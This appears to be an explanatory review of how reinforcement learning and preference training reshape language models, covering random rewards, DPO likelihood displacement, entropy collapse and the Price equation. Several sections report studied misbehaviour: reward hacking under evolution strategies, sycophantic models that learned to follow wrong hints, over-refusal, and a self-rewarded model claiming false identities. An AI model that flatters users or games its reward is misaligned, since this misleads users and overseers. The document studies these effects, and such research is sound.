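When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, they no longer saw a reliable gain. In some of these runs, they took only one gradient step per batch, which keeps the probability ratio r at 1, so clipping never applies. But those runs also made one-eighth as many updates, which could explain why accuracy stayed flat. In other runs, they deleted clipping from the loss and kept the number of updates the same. Accuracy then varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy.

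Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare reinforcement learning algorithms on the same Qwen model. RLOO and REBEL, which closely follow the policy gradient or natural policy gradient, left accuracy flat. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted toward whichever was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. The toy result supports the idea that GRPO favors behavior that is already likely, but the conflicting results across seeds suggest that this bias is too weak to determine the outcome in a language model.

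### Objections to the clipping account

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the Qwen experiment several times with and without clipping. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without it and sometimes declined with it. A Llama model already trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy in 100 steps without clipping, but then its gradients exploded and its accuracy collapsed. Qwen's policy became more concentrated with clipping and more varied without it, yet accuracy could rise in either case.

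They also calculated that the ordinary part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping provides no meaningful signal. This argument is weaker than their experiments because, under random rewards, the ordinary part averages to zero while the correction can keep pushing in one direction. In a simple random walk whose steps are 17 times as large as a steady push, the accumulated push matches the typical random drift after about 17², or 289, steps. Shao and colleagues ran many more updates than that.

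Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit because random rewards fall on fewer wrong answers. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are right. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, correct marking would give the right answers a combined advantage of 12 × 4/16 = 3. Random marking gives them zero on average, so they lose an expected 3 compared with correct marking. The expected loss is also 3 for a model with 4 right answers out of 16. The calculation helps explain why accuracy fluctuates less as a strong model improves, but not why accuracy should rise. As Shao and colleagues point out, if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalized ones are too.

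Another possible cause is contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the test problems during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate was zero. When they trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady gains, but random rewards produced no reliable gain.

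Part of the original gain also came from a low baseline. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen models did much worse with the official chat template than without it, so training partly adapted the models to the template. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, notes that critics put the baseline at 64.3% rather than 49.4%. With the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the untrained model with a better prompt.

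### The same random rewards for two models

Contamination can't explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. With random rewards, accuracy rose by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%, at a checkpoint from early in mid-training, the stage after general pretraining when the data include more task-focused material. Four of the eight runs from this checkpoint ended between 59% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the gain. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, with gains above 10 points at only three.

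Mao and colleagues then separated the effect of the model from that of its training data. They saved answers from this checkpoint and from one at the end of pretraining, assigned the answers random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on each set, with 16 runs per combination.

| Source of the answers | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
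| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

With each set of answers, the two models received identical training data and rewards, but the mid-training model gained more, so the difference must come from how the models respond to training. The averages are more informative than the best runs, which the researchers could identify only by checking the correct answers. But even an average can rise by chance, because a model at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5.

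In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have learned to solve particular problems from random tokens, so training more likely brought out general habits, such as working in steps and giving the answer in the expected format. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism could be this superficial.

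The prompts can also determine whether random rewards help or hurt. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that random rewards on a narrow set of math prompts can improve a model that already tends to answer them correctly. On a broad mixture of prompts, random rewards made the policy more random and damaged its abilities.

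The evidence now points to the starting model as the main factor. Random updates change the policy, and some runs will find a much better way of answering if one is already close to the model's default. Clipping may help in some Qwen runs, and contamination probably inflated the MATH-500 results, but gains can occur without either. This is still disputed. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* keeps the clipping explanation, and the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

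Correct rewards still matter a great deal for some models. On the new arithmetic problems, OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones.

### Random search around the starting weights

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) kept the correct reward but removed the gradient. Its method, RandOpt, makes up to several thousand copies of a model and adds a little random noise to each copy's weights, without using results from the other copies. It then scores every copy on a training set, keeps the best 50 and has them vote on the answer to each new question.

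This method would be hopeless for an untrained network, and it gave little benefit to small pretrained models. But in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of random changes that improved performance on a task grew with model size. On some tasks, most random changes helped. Gan and Isola suggest that this may partly explain the gains from random rewards, because an update in an arbitrary direction then has a good chance of helping.

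With equal training compute, RandOpt matched or beat PPO and GRPO in most tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters. The tests covered math, coding, story writing and chemistry. But the comparison favored RandOpt, which used 50 votes per question while the PPO and GRPO models answered once. On a number puzzle, PPO and GRPO reached about 79% with voting, while one RandOpt run with 2,000 copies reached 70%. The single best copy did much worse than the group of 50. Gan and Isola trained one model to imitate the group with little loss of accuracy, but that step used gradients.

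Even so, the result reveals a lot about the starting model, because RandOpt gets so little information from the reward. Choosing the best of 5,000 copies conveys at most about 12 bits, the equivalent of 12 yes-or-no answers. Choosing a group of 50 conveys about 400 bits, roughly a 50-character line of text. Either amount is far too little to teach a model algebra or chemistry, so nearly all of the skill must come from pretraining.

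Some of the improvement was only in formatting. RandOpt brought a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 86.7% on a test of grade-school math. Of that score, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but formatted in a way the checker rejected, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong. Formatting also accounted for a large part of GRPO's gain.

The comparison supports the view that the starting model explains more of the benchmark gains than the gradient path does, at least for skills close to what the model can already do. RandOpt's gains leveled off with larger models and more copies, and Gan and Isola leave open whether it can produce very new skills. Good weights may also be common but hard to identify. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař compared RandOpt-style selection with searches confined to a few directions, using the same number of trials.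 The confined searches did better in two tests and worse in the other two.

### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

Evolution strategies also change the weights at random, but they build on earlier results. At each step, they score many altered copies of the model and move its weights toward the changes that scored well. They don't backpropagate through the network, but their average step approximates the gradient of a smoothed version of the reward. They are therefore better thought of as another way to optimize the same reward than as a control without a gradient.

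In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. They report more stable training and less reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developers did not intend) than with reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that evolution strategies favor weights that still score well after small changes, so they would be less likely to find exploits that depend on precise weights.

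Forgetting may be worse, however. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports a severe loss of earlier abilities in a comparison with GRPO. In Gan and Isola's experiments, the random changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt performance on others, which a reward covering only one task doesn't penalize. This could explain the forgetting. These results come from separate studies, so they don't establish that less reward hacking must come with more forgetting, but they suggest that the choice of method can affect behavior the reward doesn't measure.

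### Equal scores and different behavior

A benchmark such as MATH-500 checks only the final answer, so models can reach similar scores in different ways. Shao and colleagues recorded both accuracy and the use of code for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 150 steps.

| Reward | Accuracy | Answers that use code |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.4% | 65% |
| Correct answers | 78.2% | 47% |
| Most common answer | 76.4% | 72% |
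| Wrong labels | 73.6% | 86% |
| Boxed answer | 71.4% | 93% |
| Random | 65.0% | 82% |

The model trained on correct answers and the model trained on the most common answers differ by less than two points in accuracy, but one uses code much less than the starting model and the other uses it more. They may also solve different problems. If their mistakes never overlapped, exactly one of them would be right on about 45% of the test.

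Gan and Isola's altered copies can have similar math scores but perform differently in chemistry or coding. RandOpt's benchmark success therefore doesn't show that random search and GRPO produce models that behave alike. Testing that would require comparing the models' answers to the same prompts, including prompts unrelated to the reward.

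## Tracking how single updates spread to other responses

Researchers can also take one gradient step at a time and measure how each step changes responses that are not part of the objective. This can show how two models with the same score come to behave differently.

### How raising one response moves others

A language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so a step that makes one response more likely changes others too. For each response, let g be the gradient of its log-probability. If training moves the weights a small distance η along the gradient of response y, the log-probability of another response z changes by about

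η · (g_y · g_z).

The product g_y · g_z multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. When the gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, so a step that raises or lowers y moves z the same way.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of a single update on other responses into three factors. The first is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target, which sets the size and direction of the update. The second is a similarity measure built from the gradients, which determines how much the update affects another input. The third accounts for probabilities having to add up to 1. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, for example, training on a picture of a 4 also makes the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look alike.

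Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and tracked responses that were not in the training data. During supervised fine-tuning, rephrasings of the correct response became slightly more likely at first and less likely later. As the model gets closer to its target, each update does less to raise the probability of similar responses, while the correct response keeps taking probability from all the others. Random strings of words, which have little in common with the correct response, became less likely from the start.

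A good response to one training question also became more likely as a response to a different one. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers with facts or phrases it learned for another question. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same three-factor formula to study over-refusal, where a model declines harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

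### How preference training can lower both responses

DPO's loss depends only on how much the preferred response's probability has grown relative to the rejected one's since training began. Suppose both start at 1%. If the preferred response rises to 5% and the rejected one stays at 1%, the ratio between them grows fivefold. If they instead fall to 0.5% and 0.1%, the ratio also grows fivefold, so the loss is the same. In the second case, 1.4 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones.

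By 2024, several groups had noticed that the probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses often fall during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". Earlier papers had attributed the fall to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary. Displacement still occurred when they trained on a single prompt with one-token responses, and it also occurred in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning.

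Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the average probability of "No" over ten prompts from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

A made-up example shows how "Yes" can gain. A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of a vector for that token and a hidden vector for the prompt. The token vectors are (3, 1) for "No", (4, 0) for "Never" and (−3, 1) for "Yes", and the hidden vector starts at (1, 3). If DPO trains only the hidden vector, every step moves it in the direction (−1, 1), which is the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never".

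| Hidden vector | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | "No" divided by "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 7 |
| (0.5, 3.5) | 90.9% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 20 |
| (0, 4) | 49.5% | 0.9% | 49.5% | 55 |
| (−0.5, 4.5) | 4.7% | 0.03% | 95.2% | 148 |

The loss falls at every step because the ratio in the last column keeps growing. "No" and "Never" both have a large positive first coordinate, which here stands for a negative answer. Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction points toward "Yes". If each token had its own logit, DPO would raise the logit of "No" and lower that of "Never" by the same amount, and the probability of "No" could only rise.

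Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for very small gradient steps, treating the hidden vectors as directly trainable. For longer responses, they derived a similarity score from the hidden vectors of the two responses and tested it by training on groups of 512 pairs. Training on higher-scoring groups reduced the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on low-scoring groups increased it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

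The low-scoring groups also count against the claim that the preferred responses' log-probability inevitably falls, which *MaPPO* (2025) attributes to Rafailov and colleagues. They argue that the average change in this log-probability equals minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. That is true if the preferred responses are distributed like samples from the starting model, but a real dataset may not meet this condition.

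### A model trained to refuse that refused less

Razin and colleagues also used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and the researchers labeled refusals as preferred. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals.

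Training reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. As with "No" and "Never", training the models to prefer one refusal over another moved probability to responses of the opposite kind, even though the data contained no reward for complying.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Training only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal also caused damage.

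The data, the loss and the starting model all contributed to the result. The stated objective was refusal, but most of the data compared one refusal with another, and the implemented loss allowed the probability of both to fall. The starting model's representations then determined which responses gained that probability. The experiment doesn't establish whether the update rule matters, because the theory assumes plain gradient descent and the refusal tests did not compare Adam with alternatives.

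### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland found another reason why nearly every response they tracked became less likely during DPO. When training lowers a token's probability, the softmax gradient lowers that token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its token's current probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase, which they call the squeezing effect.

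For four tokens with separate logits, the table shows the result of one large step (step size 2) that pushes down either the least likely token or the most likely one.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 87.4% | 48.0% |
| B | 20% | 9.2% | 37.3% |
| C | 9% | 3.3% | 13.5% |
| D | 1% | 0.04% | 1.3% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point, but A gains 17 points, nearly all from B and C. Pushing down A spreads the probability more evenly. This is one reason to sample the rejected responses from the current model. Those responses are usually fairly likely, while a fixed dataset from another source often contains rejected responses that the model would almost never write.

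Squeezing alone can't explain the one-token displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments. With separate logits, pushing "No" up and "Never" down has opposite effects on all other tokens, and those effects cancel. Once longer responses diverge, the two pushes act on tokens that follow different text, so their effects no longer cancel exactly.

To find where the probability went in their language models, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response and added up the log-probabilities. During DPO, this total rose from −113 to −63. The log-probability of the preferred response rose less during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good response, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the increase in these tokens' probability may be why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

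To fix this, they trained on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones during supervised fine-tuning, so that DPO no longer pushed down responses that were already very unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained the standard way, winning 47% of comparisons against it. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

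Later papers have found the effect in other settings and tried to limit it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fall in Pythia-410M, most sharply for responses that were already unlikely, and it weakens the gradients responsible. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, traces squeezing to rejected responses that the model can already rule out easily. The DPO loss on these pairs is small, but it often still pushes the rejected responses down too strongly, so the paper proposes giving the pairs less weight. *MaPPO* also reduces the downward push on rejected responses. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that DPO can shift probability to an output that was already the most likely, even if it was neither the preferred nor the rejected one, which makes the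 result sensitive to biases left by the supervised stage.

Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of wrong answers, so it can have similar side effects. *SPS* (2026) extends the squeezing argument from single tokens to whole responses. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), which studies models trained as agents, adds up the effects of all the sampled responses on one another. If the responses' gradients are similar enough and those of failed attempts are much larger than those of successful ones, every sampled response becomes less likely, including the successful ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies Ren's framework to GRPO and proposes a score for identifying harmful token updates before training makes them.

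### Response length in GRPO

Response length can also change without being rewarded, but GRPO's length bias comes directly from its formula. The division by response length that Liu and colleagues identified favors short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

Overall, the bias therefore favors shorter responses when accuracy is high and longer ones when it is low, as *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. The paper describes the bias as minor in GRPO, where the upward and downward pushes roughly balance, and stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses rather than individual tokens. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests a larger effect in GRPO, but Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

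*RL in Name Only* (2025) provides better evidence that the formula is responsible. It found the same bias in a form of supervised fine-tuning that uses both right and wrong answers, which produced longer responses than a version trained only on right ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right answers with training on only wrong ones and found the same pattern of performance with and without the length bias. The bias can therefore change response length without explaining which training data improves accuracy.

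The length bias is part of the implemented objective, so other changes to the loss can alter it too. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes several ways to weight tokens, such as DAPO's rule that every token in a batch counts equally. The bias acts only on problems with both right and wrong sampled answers, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the range of such problems shrinks from both ends as training proceeds.

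### Why reinforcement learning reduces diversity

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. It is zero when the policy always gives the same response. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived how one update changes it. If Δz is the change in each response's logit, a small step changes the entropy by about

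−Cov(log π, Δz),

where π is the policy and the covariance is positive if likely responses tend to get the larger increases. Policy gradient methods give larger increases to responses with higher advantages, so entropy falls when the responses a model already favors also earn more.

In the earlier three-answer model, A starts with probability 0.6 and B and C with 0.2 each, and A and B are correct. Under natural policy gradient, entropy initially falls by about 0.13 times the step size. If B and C were correct instead, entropy would initially rise by about 0.26 times the step size. A pretrained model is usually closer to the first case, since its likely answers are right more often than its unlikely ones.

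Cui and colleagues trained eleven models with GRPO and two other algorithms, without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. A simple curve fitted the relationship between performance R and entropy H,

R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve predicts a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero.

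Some loss of entropy is unavoidable when a model learns to stop giving wrong answers. In the three-answer model, entropy starts at 0.95. Removing the wrong answer, C, while keeping the 3 to 1 ratio between A and B lowers it to 0.56. Plain policy gradient then moves all the probability to A, which lowers entropy to zero. Only the drop from 0.56 to zero is a loss of diversity among correct answers, and total entropy doesn't distinguish it from the first drop.

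Cui and colleagues propose two ways to slow the fall in entropy. Both limit how much the tokens that contribute most to the covariance can affect an update, one through clipping and the other through a KL penalty. *Recipe*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library verl, reports that the methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Those gains suggest that some of the lost entropy was useful.

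The formula may describe real training less well than these results suggest. Cui and colleagues report that measured changes in entropy matched the covariance exactly, but *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found generally weak correlations between them. That paper suggests that the theory fails because it assumes SGD, while the training used a different optimizer. Mukherjee and colleagues showed that SGD can train these models about as well as AdamW, so repeating the measurement with both optimizers would test this explanation and show how much the update rule affects entropy.

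### Is the objective or the path responsible?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the objective. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The ratio between two responses y and z is then

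π(y)/π(z) = [π₀(y)/π₀(z)] · e^((R(y) − R(z))/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy and R is the reward. If β is 0.001, a difference in reward of only 0.01 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity falls "by construction", whichever algorithm does the training.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every response keeps some probability. Both conclusions follow from the mathematics, but they depend on different definitions of collapse. With a β of 0.001, a wrong answer's probability relative to a right one shrinks by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. The wrong answer still has a nonzero probability, but no one would ever sample it.

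When two responses earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, however small β is. GX-Chen and colleagues make this point on the project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) and treat it as a problem, because a model that starts with a strong preference for one solution keeps it. The optimum can therefore explain why training doesn't make rare correct answers more common relative to frequent ones, but not why they become rarer.

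*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives that further loss from the training path. For plain policy gradient with separate logits, the log of the ratio between responses i and j changes at the rate

p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j,

where p is a response's current probability and a is its advantage. If two responses have the same positive advantage, the more likely one pulls further ahead, as A does in the three-answer model.

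A KL penalty pulls the ratio of A to B back toward 3 to 1. With separate logits and exact gradients, training would eventually reach that ratio. But once nearly all probability is on A, the pull is proportional to both β and B's probability, so a weak penalty may take far longer than a normal training run to restore B. Without a penalty, as in Cui and colleagues' runs, nothing pulls the ratio back.

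Each explanation comes with a remedy, but neither remedy shows which explanation is correct. Both change the rewards, which can restore diversity whatever caused the loss. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good responses that started out unlikely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by how often the outcome appears in the group. In its two-dimensional grid task with four equally good regions, GRPO settled mostly on one region, while the modified version found all four.

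A third possible cause is that the model can't represent the ideal policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them correct. Suppose only two imperfect policies are available. The first is correct 93% of the time and spreads its probability among the correct outputs much as the starting model does. The second is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. With these numbers, the second policy scores higher on the penalized objective when β is below about 0.064, so even an exact optimizer would choose the less diverse policy.

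Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the ideal policy's shape is not the whole explanation. They trained models to prove theorems in Lean, always targeting the starting model's distribution with incorrect proofs filtered out, and varied only how the loss measured distance from that target. Measures that penalize missing parts of the target proved more theorems when the model had 256 attempts, while those that penalize wrong answers more heavily did better with a single attempt. If the models could match the target exactly and training ran to completion, all these losses would lead to the same policy, so the difference must come from the limits of the model or from the training path.

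An experiment to separate the three explanations needs prompts with a short list of equally rewarded correct answers, so that researchers can calculate every answer's probability. They would train with a known KL penalty and compare the ratios between these probabilities before and after training. If the ratios stay the same, the shape of the optimum is enough to explain the result. If the answers that were more likely at the start have become even more likely relative to the others, the cause is either the training path or the limits of the model.

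To tell these apart, researchers would repeat the run with the same objective but different starting weights. They would first use supervised fine-tuning to bring the model close to the filtered distribution, but would still measure the KL penalty from the original model. They would then calculate the penalized reward of both final policies.

| Explanation | Ratios among correct answers in the ordinary run | Run that starts near the filtered distribution | Policy with the higher penalized reward |
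|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the optimum | Unchanged | Stays diverse | About equal |
| Training path | Early leaders gain | Stays diverse | The diverse one |
| Limits of the model | A few answers gain | Loses diversity | The concentrated one |

The last column is the most informative because it doesn't depend on how long the second run lasts. If the diverse policy has the higher penalized reward, an exact optimizer would not have returned the concentrated one, so the loss of diversity must come from the path training took. Repeating the ordinary run with SGD, AdamW and natural policy gradient would then show how much of that loss is due to the update rule.

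## Measuring traits the reward does not mention, from sycophancy to reward-seeking

Training can change traits that it does not reward. Diversity is one, and a model may also become more sycophantic or more inclined to work out what its grader rewards. An equation from evolutionary biology describes how any such trait changes at each step of training.

### The Price equation

Suppose a model flatters the user in 40% of its responses to a prompt. The flattering responses are correct 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. The reward depends only on correctness.

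| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the user | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Doesn't | 30% | 30% | 60% |

If training removes the wrong responses and keeps the proportions among the correct ones, flattering responses make up 30 of the remaining 60 points, so flattery rises from 40% to 50% even though the reward has no term for it.

To write this as an equation, let p(y) be the probability of response y before an update and p′(y) its probability afterwards, and let ω(y) = p′(y)/p(y). In the example, ω is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. Let s(y) be the trait score, here 1 for a flattering response and 0 for any other, and let s′(y) be the score of the same response after the update. The average trait level T starts at E[s], where E is an average over responses from the old policy. After the update, it is

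T′ = Σ p′(y)s′(y) = Σ p(y)ω(y)s′(y) = E[ωs′].

Now write s′ as s + Δs and subtract the old level:

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs].

Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so ω averages 1. That makes the first two terms a covariance, and the result is the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

For the flattery example, E[ωs] is 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.5. Subtracting the starting level of 0.4 gives the 10-point rise. The derivation assumes only that the old policy could already produce every response the new one can.

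The covariance is the selection term, and the last part is the transmission term. A flattering text stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it, so the transmission term is zero for traits measured from the text alone. It can be nonzero for internal traits, because the same text may produce different activity in the model once the weights have changed.

George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. Soubki and colleagues derived it for post-training, and they call the rise or fall of a trait "trait hitchhiking" when training selects for or against the trait but the reward doesn't target it. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), which gives the biological version, calls the split into selection and transmission an accounting correspondence rather than a law of change. This is also true in post-training, because the equation holds for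 every update, whatever caused it, and computing ω requires the updated model.

It therefore can't forecast a training run. In the example, the first update raises flattery by 10 points, but the next doesn't raise it because every remaining response is correct and there is nothing left to select. Soubki and colleagues note that a forecast would also need an assumption about how the policy and the trait measurements change.

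### Training with a user's hints

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. They trained it on arithmetic questions with four answer choices, and most prompts included a hint such as "Another person suggested D." The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a control condition had no hints. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

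To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They compared how often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it with how often it chose that same answer when the hint suggested a different wrong one. This comparison excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

| Hints correct during training | Runs that came to follow almost every wrong hint |
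|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Averaged over seeds, the running total of the Price estimates ended within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition. This agreement shows that a modest number of sampled responses is enough to track the trait's spread, but it doesn't confirm a theory about why the trait spread, because the Price equation is an identity.

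The correlation with reward clearly mattered. All five runs that became sycophantic had hints that were right more than 25% of the time, which is the accuracy of guessing among four options. But within a condition, only the seed differed between the models that followed wrong hints and those that did not. The seed determined both which questions came up and which responses the model sampled. Three seeds are too few to tell whether 75% accuracy is riskier than 50%.

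An exact optimizer of the reward would not have produced any of the five sycophantic models. The control model learned to answer 99% of the test questions correctly without a hint, so the skill was learnable. A model that always follows the hint is right only as often as the hint is, which loses a lot of reward when hints are 50% accurate. The early gains from following hints probably kept these models from learning to answer the questions themselves, because once all eight responses to a question repeat the hint, they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. The runs were short, so more training might still have changed the outcome.

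The training path therefore selected sycophancy in this experiment, but only where the reward correlation allowed it. The experiment varied the hints and the seed but not the optimizer or the starting model, so the effects of the last two remain untested here.

Seeds can matter even more when the reward itself depends on the model. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO on questions mostly about itself, and used the model's own rating of each answer, from 0 to 9, as the reward. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, 30 with each of two ways of asking for the rating. They ended in very different places. One model claimed to be Llama-3, another the Guardian Angel of China, and some produced strings of hyphenated words. Before training, the model always denied having feelings, but many of the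 trained versions claimed to have them. (Many had also begun to answer "yes" to almost any question.)

A chance event early in such a run changes the ratings as well as the answers, so it can reinforce itself in a way it couldn't with a fixed arithmetic checker. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project, and it is better read as an extreme case than as an estimate of how much ordinary runs vary.

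### Features inside the model

Soubki and colleagues also tracked internal traits in Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 GRPO steps on grade-school math. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity at one layer into separate features. They chose 15 of the 32,768 features: five whose activity had the most positive correlation with reward before training, five with the most negative correlation, and five with almost none.

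They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so a given response always produced the same feature activity and the transmission term was zero. The Price estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes from step to step.

Features that began with a positive correlation with reward generally became more active, and those with a negative correlation became less active. The controls changed little. This is better evidence for the role of reward correlations than the match with the Price estimates, because the researchers measured the correlations before training began. The correlations predicted the direction of the changes but not their size. Most of the change happened in the first three to five steps, while accuracy on the math problems kept improving after that.

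Forecasting is harder when the training data contain no such correlation to measure. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest in which researchers used supervised fine-tuning to increase or decrease each of 24 traits and measured the effect on all of them. Entrants predicted the results before seeing the data. An uninformative entry would score about 0, and the highest possible score was 0.85. The best outside entry scored 0.36 or 0.28, depending on how the organizers counted its blank predictions. An entry based on human psychology scored 0.30.

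### Sycophancy that raises the reward

In the arithmetic experiment, agreeing with the user earned nothing by itself. Many developers instead train on human preferences, or on a reward model fitted to them, where flattery may raise the score directly.

In the earlier flattery example, suppose a rater gives 1 point for a correct response and an extra 0.1 if it is flattering. Once all responses are correct and half are flattering, the covariance between reward and flattery is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. Training therefore keeps raising flattery until every response contains it. With a reward for correctness alone, the covariance at the same point is zero.

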